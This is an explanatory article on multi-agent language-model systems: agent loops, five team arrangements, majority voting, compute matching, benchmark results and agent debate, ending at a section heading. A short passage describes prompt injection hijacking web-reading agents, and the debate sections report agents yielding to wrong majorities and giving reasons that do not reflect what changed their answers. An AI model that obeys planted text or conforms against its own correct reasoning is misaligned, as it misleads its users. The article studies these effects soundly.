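# Multi-agent language-model frameworks: debate, group conversation, agent graphs and their transfer between domains

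## What a multi-agent language-model system is made of

A multi-agent language-model system is a program that calls a language model several times, usually with different instructions, and uses the output of some calls as input to others before it returns an answer or takes an action. Developers use such systems to write software, gather information about companies and answer exam questions. Each call is an ordinary language-model call, and the design is in the code that connects them, which determines what input each call receives and when the run ends.

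### From a model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It represents text as *tokens*, integers that each stand for a short piece of text, such as a common word or part of a rarer one. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program then picks one, which is called *sampling*, appends it and repeats. The *temperature* setting controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero ("greedy decoding"), it always picks the most likely token. Above zero, the same question can get different answers on different tries, which is why it can help to ask one model five times.

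The model keeps nothing between calls, so anything it should take into account has to be in the prompt. The *context window* limits how much fits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, defines it as the maximum number of tokens for one call, input and output together.

A model on its own also has no information about events after its training. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) names outdated information, fluent false statements and the finite context window as the limitations that lead developers to attach search engines, databases and other components. The model uses these components through a *tool call*, which is output in an agreed format that specifies an action for the surrounding program to take. The program runs the search or opens the file, appends the result to the prompt and calls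 the model again. Bolin describes this loop as ending when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

An *agent* is a language model that runs with its own role prompt (the standing instruction that defines its part), its own message history and, often, tools. Two agents can be the same model running with separate prompts and histories.

### The formal description

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as four components:

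$$S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$$

$A$ is the set of agents. $E$ is their shared environment, meaning the files, websites and databases their tools act on. $C$ is the communication topology, a list of which agents may message which others. $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns work and decides who acts next) may overrule the others, whether memory persists between rounds, and when the system stops. The system is single-agent if $A$ has one member and multi-agent if it has more.

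Each agent has a model, a set of tool calls it may make, a memory, and a decision function $\pi$ that turns its history so far into its next action. At step $t$ the agent with history $h_t$ does the following:

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

It chooses an action $\alpha_t$, the environment returns an observation $o_t$, and the program appends both to the history ($\oplus$ means "append").

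Take an invented case. A draft article puts a company's 2025 revenue at $4.2 billion, and an agent has to check the figure.

- $h_0$ holds the role prompt and the task.
- $h_1$ adds a search for the company's filings, and the list that came back.
- $h_2$ adds a request for the annual report, and its income statement, which shows $3.9 billion.
- $h_3$ adds a search inside the report for the missing $0.3 billion, and a note saying that the company sold a division during the year and reports that division's revenue separately.

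The agent now answers that $3.9 billion is the reported figure and that $4.2 billion includes the sold division.

On each call, the model rereads everything that came before. Suppose the role prompt and task take 1,000 tokens and each action with its result adds 2,000. The model reads 1,000 tokens on the first call, 19,000 on the tenth, and 100,000 across all ten. Bolin confirms that the data sent grows with the square of the conversation's length, though providers can cache the unchanged beginning of a prompt to avoid most of the repeated computation. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which its makers call compaction. The systems that Kim and colleagues tested cut the history off instead. Both methods can lose detail, which is one reason to divide a long task among agents with shorter histories. Dividing the task can also lose detail, because agents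 share what they have learned only through messages, which are normally much shorter than the histories behind them.

### Five arrangements, one task

Kim and colleagues compare five arrangements, each of which can carry out the revenue check. The example above used the *single* agent, which keeps one history and follows one line of work.

In the *independent* arrangement, three agents each receive the whole task and work alone. One reads the income statement and reports $3.9 billion. Another finds press coverage and reports $4.2 billion. The third finds both figures and the note that reconciles them. An aggregator then collects the three outputs. In Kim and colleagues' version, it joins the texts without comparing them or taking a vote, so the user has to resolve the contradiction. They chose this design to isolate the effect of working in parallel. Other designs called "independent" do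 take a vote, so a bad score for this version is not evidence against voting.

A *decentralized* system starts the same way, but each agent then reads the other two answers and revises its own, for a set number of rounds, and the system returns the consensus. The agent that relied on press coverage sees the note about the sold division and changes its answer. If two agents had relied on the press, however, the one with the correct figure might have switched to their incorrect one.

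Under *centralized* control, an orchestrator divides the job among the agents before they start. In Kim and colleagues' finance runs, for example, one agent took regulation and news, another the securities filings, and another the effect on operations. For the revenue check, the news agent returns $4.2 billion and the filings agent $3.9 billion, each only to the orchestrator. The orchestrator detects the gap and, in a second round, sends the operations agent to find out whether the company sold anything. Every result passes through the orchestrator, which can catch errors, but if it misreads the note, no other agent is in a position to correct it.

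The *hybrid* arrangement keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct routes between the other agents. The filings agent can query the operations agent about the missing $0.3 billion without waiting for the next round of assignments. That may save time, but it adds messages and creates more ways for two agents to work from different versions of the facts.

The number of model calls follows from the wiring. Let $K$ be the number of agents (not counting an orchestrator), $s$ the steps each takes per round, $T$ the number of rounds and $p$ the number of rounds of direct messages between peers. Kim and colleagues give orders of magnitude. Read as plain counts, they come to this:

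| Arrangement | Who reads whose output | Model calls | With $K=3$, $s=3$, $T=2$, $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | nobody else's | $s$ | 3 |
| Independent | the aggregator reads all | $Ks + 1$ | 10 |
| Decentralized | every agent reads every other | $TKs + 1$ | 19 |
| Centralized | orchestrator and agents read each other | $TKs + T$ | 20 |
| Hybrid | as centralized, plus some peers | $TKs + T + p$ | 21 |

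Researchers disagree about what counts as a multi-agent system. Kim and colleagues count the independent arrangement because it has several agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for auditing such comparisons, calls a system multi-agent only if at least one call reads what a separate line of calls has produced. By that test, taking a mechanical vote over independent samples is a single-agent method, however many samples there are. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use a chain of workers, each passing results to the next, as their main multi-agent system. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reclassifies this chain as one agent thinking for longer. Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about "multi-agent systems" while studying different kinds of system.

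### How the families arrived

Software with several interacting agents existed decades before language models, but those agents mostly exchanged messages in fixed formats. The language-model versions took shape in 2023. Du and colleagues had copies of a model debate a question, CAMEL paired two agents in complementary roles, and Microsoft's AutoGen let agents talk in a group chat. Graph frameworks came next. In LangGraph, from 2024, the developer writes agents as nodes and the permitted routes between them as edges. In 2025 OpenAI and Google released agent toolkits for production use, and Anthropic described the multi-agent system behind its own research product. Chen and colleagues survey several shared protocols, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, and Agent-to-Agent, which carries messages between agents. As of late 2026, developers also run teams far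 larger than the three to five agents of a typical experiment.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to spend several calls on one question involves no conversation at all. *Majority vote* means taking the most frequent answer among independent samples. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) writes it as

$$V(y_1, \dots, y_N) = \arg\max_y \mathrm{freq}(y)$$

If five samples put the revenue at 3.9, 4.2, 3.9, 3.9 and 4.0, the vote returns 3.9. When all the samples come from one model, the method is called *self-consistency*, after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The paper's method is to prompt the model to reason step by step, sample several chains of reasoning, and keep the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning behind it.

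In the simplest case, there are two possible answers and the samples are independent. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three is right with probability $0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$, and a vote of five with probability 0.683. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time, but whose right answer still gets the most votes because its wrong answers are scattered. The guide also reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's 2022 model PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40.

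Taking more samples makes a majority vote more accurate only when the correct answer is the model's most common one, so the guide's claim that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples is also too strong. When a wrong answer is the most common, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. For example, if each sample is independently right with probability 0.4, a vote of three is right with probability 0.352. Samples from a single model also tend to share mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller than it would be if the samples were independent.

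Voting also needs answers that a program can count, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Three written reports on a company will never match word for word. For such output, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a different baseline, in which several samples are generated independently and one further model call takes them all as input and selects or combines them. This is already a multi-agent system by the communication test, and the smallest possible one.

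### Counting calls and matching compute

A debate with $K$ agents and $T$ rounds needs at least $KT$ model calls, because every agent answers in every round and each answer takes at least one call. Five agents debating for three rounds therefore need at least 15 calls. Here, the first, independent answers count as round one, so a paper that counts only the later exchanges will give a $T$ that is one lower for the same run. Tool calls raise the total, because an agent may need several model calls to reach one answer, and a judge or orchestrator adds its own calls.

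Those 15 calls cost more than 15 separate samples, because from round two onwards the agents also read each other. Let a prompt take $c$ tokens and an answer $\ell$ tokens, so that one sample costs $c + \ell$. In each round after the first, each of the $K$ agents reads $K-1$ answers of length $\ell$. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds this reading to the $KT$ calls and divides by the cost of one sample, which gives the number of independent samples that the same tokens would buy:

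$$k_{\text{tok}} = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)\,r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

With three agents and two rounds, this is $6 + 6r$, or between 6 and 12 samples. With five agents and three rounds, it is $15 + 40r$. One experiment of that size ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. A debate used 19,571 tokens per question and a single sample used 874, so a debate used as many tokens as about 22 samples. The formula gives the same number if the answer makes up a little under a fifth of a sample's tokens. If agents reread all earlier rounds and not just the last one, the reading term grows with the square of $T$, and the total for five agents and three rounds becomes $15 + 75r$.

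*Matched compute* means a comparison in which the single agent may use as much of a stated resource as the group. It matters which resource is stated, because matching one does not match the others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six that a study might match: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools or checkers.

An easy way to compare a multi-agent system with a single agent is to give both the same number of model calls. *MADIAVE* (2025), a study of extracting product attributes, compares two agents over five rounds with one agent run ten times. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares a debate of three agents over three rounds with a vote among nine independent samples. Even with equal calls, the debate processes more tokens because its later rounds reread a growing transcript.

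Tran and Kiela give single-agent and multi-agent systems equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers don't count toward the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a single agent gets all of them, while each worker in a chain of four gets 250. The budget also excludes the tokens workers use to read one another's output, so systems with equal budgets can still cost different amounts to run.

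Kim and colleagues are less clear about what they matched. They say in one passage that they matched the maximum number of iterations, and in others that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. Yet their settings cap the single agent at 10 iterations and allow the decentralized system 27 (three agents, three rounds and three iterations per round). Their token figure may well be right, but it is hard to reconcile with matched iterations.

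An exact match in tokens is often impossible, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that it is also unnecessary, because what a result can show depends on which method used more. If the debate that uses as many tokens as 22 samples does no better than a vote over five, its conversation has brought no benefit for the extra tokens. If the debate wins, that settles little, because a vote over 22 samples might have done as well. The conversation can be credited only if the debate beats a vote that was allowed at least as many tokens.

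## Deciding whether a task needs more than one agent

One agent is cheaper to run and easier to debug than several, so there should be a reason to add a second. The usual reason is that the task requires a broad search. If a question needs facts from thirty companies' filings, thirty agents can search at the same time because no search depends on another's results. Splitting the search also keeps each agent's history short.

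The need to separate permissions can justify using more than one agent even when the workload is small. An attacker may plant text in a web page to redirect any agent that reads it, which is called *prompt injection*. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that this can hijack an agent with full mouse and keyboard control. A developer can limit the damage by letting one agent read the web and giving the payment credentials only to another, provided the second agent doesn't simply obey whatever the first one sends.

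A separate agent can also check work without seeing the reasoning behind it, so it is less likely to repeat a misreading. But two copies of one model still share blind spots, and Zhu and Cai list correlated failure and cost as drawbacks of multi-agent designs.

But messages between agents lose detail and use tokens, and two agents may do the same work without noticing. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3.

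### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues gave all five arrangements the same tools and task prompts. They used nine models, three each from OpenAI (the GPT-5 family), Google (Gemini 2.0 and 2.5) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). All nine ran on four benchmarks, but only eight ran on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 3.7 by then. This gave 260 configurations in total. Newer models have since overtaken all nine.

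The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team replaced it.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralized | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
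| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported software bugs | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

These changes are relative, so +80.8% is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and −70.0% is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Decentralized teams did best on web search (+9.2%) and Workbench (+5.6%). On PlanCraft, even the best team, the hybrid, scored 39.1% lower. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, the change was −0.3%.

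The two extremes differ in how much their steps depend on one another. A financial question splits into news, filings and operations, which separate agents can investigate without waiting for each other. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite onto the grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two agents only added messages. Kim and colleagues' complexity score is almost the same for both benchmarks (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for PlanCraft), so difficulty doesn't explain the contrast.

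### How far to trust the 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and the single agent's success rate. One term multiplies the single agent's success rate by the number of agents (on a log scale). Its coefficient is negative, so extra agents help less when one agent already does well. The predicted benefit reaches zero when the single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule held in 15 of 16 checks on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

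The evidence for saturation is weaker than it looks. Configurations that share a benchmark are not independent observations, and when Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the interaction term became too uncertain to confirm. They still call saturation their most robust result. But the term that survived the correction is the single agent's success rate alone. Its positive coefficient shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team, which is a different claim from saturation.

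The 45% figure also depends on a second coefficient, for the number of agents, that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Varying that coefficient across its 95% interval shifts the break-even point from about 0.3 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.7 above it. The table also contains exceptions, since decentralized teams gained on Workbench from a baseline of 62.9% and centralized teams lost on Terminal-Bench from 34.4%. A baseline above 45% is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before adding agents, but the estimate is too imprecise to use 45% as a cut-off.

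They also conclude that tasks with many tools suffer most from coordination overhead, which is hard to accept as stated. By their definition, the single agent has the highest efficiency, and the coefficient on efficiency multiplied by tool count is negative. On its face, this favors teams as the number of tools increases.

### Error amplification and the prediction formula

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. In centralized teams, an orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the answer. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the run logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. The paper's average success rates (46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for independent teams and 46.3% for centralized ones) imply that independent teams failed only 1.18 times as often as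 a single agent, and centralized teams 1.01 times as often.

The regression picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula that used only model ability. However, its cross-validated $R^2$ is a modest 0.373, which means its typical error is about 21% smaller than if it always predicted the average success rate. A simpler formula with only model ability, tool count and number of agents already reached 0.360, so the team's coordination measurements added very little.

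The two results are compatible, because choosing an arrangement requires only ranking the options correctly. But the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the formula predicted success rates on that benchmark poorly. A developer with a new kind of task therefore can't use it to predict a team's success rate or to judge whether the gain would justify four times as many turns.

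Larger teams are not always better. Kim and colleagues extrapolate from their small teams to predict that ten agents would need about 157 turns per task. In their tests of up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with teams of three, five and seven on Terminal-Bench, adding testers, an explorer and an approver as the team grew. With GPT-5-mini, accuracy rose up to five agents and then fell with seven, partly because runs timed out. Extra agents helped only when the model was capable enough. Cost rose roughly in line with team size, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than the division of roles.

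### Equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela removed that ambiguity for one kind of task, questions whose answer requires combining several facts. They start from an argument in information theory. Let $C$ be everything a single agent has in its context, $Y$ the correct answer, and $M$ the messages that a team passes along instead. The messages are computed from $C$, so an agent that holds $C$ could write $M$ itself and then answer exactly as the recipient would. The lowest achievable error rate $P_e$ must therefore satisfy

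$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

This holds only for an ideal reader that uses all of $C$. Real models overlook things in long or messy contexts, and a good message may be easier to use than the material it was based on. The argument also assumes that the team works from the same information as the single agent. Agents that each run their own searches bring in facts that were never in $C$, so the inequality doesn't count against parallel research.

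Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on two question sets, FRAMES and the four-step questions of MuSiQue. They used four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and gave every system the same cap on thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8%, a two-agent debate 38.8% and a sequential chain of workers 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the debate nearly matched the single agent (42.0% against 42.6%), while the chain reached only 38.7%. The multi-agent systems clearly beat the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any system to reason usefully.

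A single agent and a multi-agent system given the same token budget may not use the same number of tokens. Gemini models working alone tended to stop well short of their budget. On MuSiQue with a 5,000-token budget, a single Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9% and a debate scored 47.0%, but telling the single agent to analyze the question at more length raised its score to 45.5%.

Tran and Kiela compared Gemini 2.5 Flash alone with the chain on 1,175 MuSiQue questions. Only the single agent was right on 124, and only the chain was right on 72. In 23 of those 124, the chain wrote down the correct answer while reasoning but gave a different final answer. It also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This helped when the single agent had stopped looking too soon, but otherwise tended to lead the chain away from the question.

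Tran and Kiela found that a chain of agents caught up with a single agent when they replaced part of the input to Qwen3-30B with mask symbols or random words. The single agent led with 30% replaced, the gap closed around 50%, and the chain led at 70%. Deleting the same share of the input, or adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic, did not give the chain a lasting lead. The better reason to use a team is therefore that the material is too corrupted or misleading for a single agent to identify what is reliable, not just that it is long.

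### When a fixed budget favors more agents

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, turn the same trade-off into a formula. Consider yes-or-no questions that an agent answers only slightly better than chance. Suppose that giving one agent compute $x$ makes its edge over chance $kx^\beta$, and that combining $N$ agents multiplies the edge by $N^s$. If the agents share a budget $B$ equally, the team's edge is

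$$N^s \cdot k\left(\frac{B}{N}\right)^{\beta} = k\,B^{\beta}\,N^{\,s-\beta}$$

More agents help exactly when $s > \beta$, that is, when combining agents pays off faster than giving one agent more compute.

Imperfect messages lower $s$, and a small loss can reverse the decision. Suppose agents vote in groups of three, and each group's result goes into another vote of three. If their errors are independent and messages lose nothing, each vote multiplies a small edge by 1.5, which gives $s = \log 1.5 / \log 3 \approx 0.37$. If messages preserve only 90% of the edge, the factor falls to 1.35 and $s$ to 0.27. With $\beta = 0.3$, the team is worth having only in the first case. Shared errors lower $s$ further. Liu and colleagues checked their thresholds only in synthetic simulations, so the formula explains why results vary but doesn't supply values for a real system.

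### Coordination against repetition

The strongest recent result in favor of teams comes from a task whose parts depend on one another. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of four Claude Opus 4.6 agents on SWE-Atlas QnA, a benchmark of 124 questions about how 11 real software projects behave. Answering usually requires building and running the software, and an answer counts only if it contains every fact on a checklist. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

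| Arrangement | Opus 4.6 | Cost per question | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 | 29.0% |
| Best of six independent runs | 37.9% | $17.76 | 31.4% |
| Four agents, work divided once | 39.5% | $5.38 | 31.4% |
| The same, with negotiation and review | 51.6% | $15.59 | 39.5% |
| The same, with messages arriving during work | 62.1% | $19.45 | 50.8% |

Dividing the work did little on its own, and with Opus 4.6 it slightly reduced the number of correct answers about software architecture, the questions that cut across the most components. Most of the gain came from letting agents negotiate the division, review each other's findings and, in the full version, message each other while working. In one example, an agent found out how to switch on detailed logging in a storage server and immediately sent the logs to its teammates. The team then got all 16 facts on the checklist.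 When agents couldn't message each other during the work, two of them considered the same logging feature but neither mentioned it, and the team got 11.

Coordination beat repetition by 24 points at nearly the same cost, but the comparison used a weak form of repetition. "Best of six" means the complete run that scored highest, not the best answer to each question, and Ren and colleagues did not merge the six answers. One more model call to combine them might have completed many of the checklists, since a single agent already supplied 84.2% of the required facts.

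Using a better model is an alternative to using a team. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, a single agent on the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 57.2%, and so gets most of the team's improvement. Ren and colleagues give no cost for that run, and they did not try their team on the newer model. If the 45% ceiling applies here, the team would improve the newer model's score by less than it improved the older one's.

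### The practitioners' dispute

In June 2025, two companies that build agents gave apparently opposite advice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans a search and sends out subagents to work in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. One task was to list the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched one after another and failed.

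The comparison did not hold compute equal. According to Anthropic figures quoted in a community post at Arize, a monitoring software company, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. Anthropic also reported that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on a web-search test. Parallel agents may therefore have helped mainly by letting the system use more tokens on the question, which is still useful if one agent can't use the extra tokens well.

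Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that splitting work makes agents unreliable. His first principle, as summarized in *Cognition / Devin*, is that agents should share the full record of what they have done, not just individual messages. His example, also discussed in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), is building a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One agent may draw the background in the style of another game while a second builds a bird that doesn't match it, because neither can see the choices the other made.

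Cognition has since changed its position, announcing in April 2026 that it now used several multi-agent designs in Devin (Cognition, 2026). It says on its blog that a narrower class of systems works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but "writes stay single-threaded", meaning that only one agent makes the changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists the designs: a separate agent that reviews code, a small model that consults a larger one on hard points, and a manager that delegates. According to the blog gu-log, the reviewer starts without the coding agent's history and finds about two bugs per proposed change, around 58% of them severe. Devin can also hand parts of a large job to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, so that they don't edit the same copy at the same time.

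Anthropic has narrowed its advice too. The same blog summarizes a later guide from the company that recommends several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material would clutter one agent's context, when work can run in parallel, and when parts of it need specialists. The two companies now mostly agree, and much of the original dispute came from the tasks they had in mind. Agents can search separately and have their results combined later, but if they edit the same program, their changes can conflict immediately.

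Developers have also run far larger teams than these. Their successes show that the arrangement can work, but showing that a task needed a team would require running a single agent on a comparable budget.

### A decision procedure

The evidence supports trying the cheap options first, in this order:

1. Run one agent on at least 50 real examples and read its failures. Stop if it is good enough. If it succeeds on more than about 45%, expect less from a team.
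2. Try the fixes that need no team: a newer model, a larger token budget, or several samples followed by a vote or a merging call.
3. List the subtasks and write down what each needs to know about the others. If most can't start until another has finished, keep one agent.
4. Mark every subtask that changes something. Let one agent make all changes to any shared object, and let the others search, advise or review. Give a subtask its own agent, whatever step 3 suggested, if it needs permissions that the rest should not have.
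5. Build the smallest team that addresses the failures from step 1. That may be an orchestrator with three workers, or just one reviewer.
6. Compare the team with a single agent that may spend at least as many tokens. Use more than 20 examples, since with 20 Kim and colleagues' success rates were uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

A manufacturer might want to know which of its 60 suppliers have recalled a product in the past five years. Suppose one agent gets through 25 suppliers before it starts mixing up companies with similar names, and a newer model gets through 35. Each supplier can be checked independently, and the work only involves reading, so an orchestrator can give 20 suppliers to each of three workers and require a date and a link for every recall. It should also give the workers the same definition of a recall so that their results are comparable. The orchestrator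 is unnecessary if a simple script that starts a fresh agent for each batch of 20 does as well with the same total budget.

Another example is an online shop that stores every price in dollars and needs to support several currencies. The refund code depends on whether the database stores the original currency or a converted amount, and the database, checkout and refund code must all round the same way. Three agents working separately would each have to guess what the others had chosen, so step 3 keeps the work with one agent. If that agent's failures are mostly rounding mistakes that the tests miss, step 5 allows a second agent to read the finished change and report problems, while the first makes all the corrections.

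## Setting up a debate between agents

Two designs from 2023 still shape most debates between agents. In one, equal agents read one another's answers and revise their own. In the other, two agents argue opposite sides before a judge.

### The basic procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the design with equal agents. It needs only ordinary model calls and a program that copies text between them:

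1. Send the question to each of $K$ agents separately. Ask each to explain its reasoning and to end with an answer in a fixed format, so that the program can find it.
2. When all have answered, give each agent the full responses of the others, repeat the question and ask for an updated answer.
3. Repeat step 2 with the latest responses until each agent has answered $T$ times.
4. Return the most frequent final answer.

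In symbols, with $M$ for the model, $q$ for the question and $y_i^{(t)}$ for agent $i$'s answer in round $t$:

$$y_i^{(1)} \sim M(q), \qquad y_i^{(t)} \sim M\big(h_i,\ \{y_j^{(t-1)} : j \neq i\}\big), \qquad \text{output} = V\big(y_1^{(T)}, \dots, y_K^{(T)}\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's own history (the question and its earlier answers) and $V$ is the majority vote.

If the agents are copies of one model with the same prompt, the temperature has to be above zero, or they will all give the same first answer and have nothing to discuss. Step 4 also needs a rule for ties, because three agents can end with three different answers. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), a separate supervisor agent decides.

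The wording of step 2 affects how readily agents give in. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" with one that offered those opinions "as additional advice". With the second prompt, agents kept their answers longer and the group's final answers were better. The ChatGPT agents were generally fairly agreeable, which the researchers suspect results from training on human feedback.

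It also matters whether an agent can tell which answer is its own. In one of Du and colleagues' transcripts, an agent describes its own earlier solution as the work of another agent. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested how labels showing who wrote a response affected three open models with up to about 10 billion parameters. Labelling a response as the model's own earlier answer, rather than a peer's, multiplied the odds that the model would choose it by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text to another place in the prompt made almost no difference.

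### One question, two outcomes

One of Du and colleagues' test questions is about attendance at a concert. Courtney says that 48 people attended, and Kelly says that this overstates the real number by 20%. If Kelly is right, the real number $x$ satisfies $1.2x = 48$, so it is 40. It is easy to take 20% off 48 by mistake, which gives 38.4.

Suppose that three agents debate this question for two rounds, and that only agent A starts with the right answer. The run could go either way:

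| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 40 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Round 2, if A persuades the others | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Round 2, if A gives in | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

In the good case, agent B tests its own answer against A's equation. Adding 20% to 38.4 gives 46.08, not 48, so B switches to 40. C makes the same check and also switches, although B's switch alone would have changed the vote.

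In the bad case, A reads two solutions that both subtract 20% from 48, concludes that it misread the question and adopts their answer. B and C each see one solution that matches theirs and one that doesn't, and keep their answers. Both runs end in unanimous agreement, so a user can't tell from the final answers which one went wrong.

Du and colleagues give a real example of the bad case, with two agents. The agent that had answered 40 called the other's solution incorrect, then took 20% off 48 itself and answered 38.4. They also found debates that began with only wrong answers and ended with the right one. In one, ChatGPT and Google's Bard were asked how long an interrupted download would take. ChatGPT first said 120 minutes and Bard said 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT worked out the correct total of 160 minutes.

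The answer that most agents start with usually wins the debate. Batra and colleagues looked at debates in which three copies of a model began with a 2–1 split and ended in agreement. In 73–83% of these debates, depending on the model, the agents settled on the majority's initial answer. That figure includes debates in which the majority was right, so it does not measure how often a correct minority loses.

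Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring that, using logic puzzles in which agents must work out who is lying. Among agents that started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up correct 34.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, 3.6%. Because these agents started out wrong, the 3.6% is not evidence that agents abandon correct judgments, though *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites it as such.

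An agent's written reasons for switching are poor evidence of what changed its answer. Batra and colleagues made agents answer right after reading their peers' messages, before they could write any reasoning. Of the agents that went on to change their answer, 48.5–65.4% already gave the new one, compared with 12.6–35.4% when agents reconsidered alone. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that gave in to a majority and found that three of four models still represented the premise behind their original answer. Agent A might therefore write that it agrees with B and C while some trace of its own solution remains.

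### The 2023 results

Du and colleagues tested the procedure on six tasks with the ChatGPT model gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. To limit cost, they mostly used three agents and two rounds, one for independent answers and one for a single exchange.

| Task | One agent | One agent reviewing its own answer | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers | 67.0% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
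| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Choosing a good chess move (pawn score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 102.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies of computer scientists | 66.0% | 68.3% | – | 73.8% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | 57.7% | – | 71.1% |
| Finding a legal chess move | 29.3% | 38.8% | – | 45.2% |

Debate came first on every task, but four of the six tests used only 100 questions, and on GSM8K its lead over voting was about the size of the reported margin of error (3.5 to 3.9 points). The researchers left voting out of the last three tasks because the responses were hard to compare. That makes sense for biographies, but MMLU answers are single letters, which a program can easily count. ChatGPT checked each biography against a list of known facts, so the score missed invented details about anything not on the list.

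Accuracy on arithmetic rose with the number of agents, and with the number of rounds up to about four. With five or more agents, the responses no longer fit in the model's context, so ChatGPT summarized them first.

### Two sides and a judge

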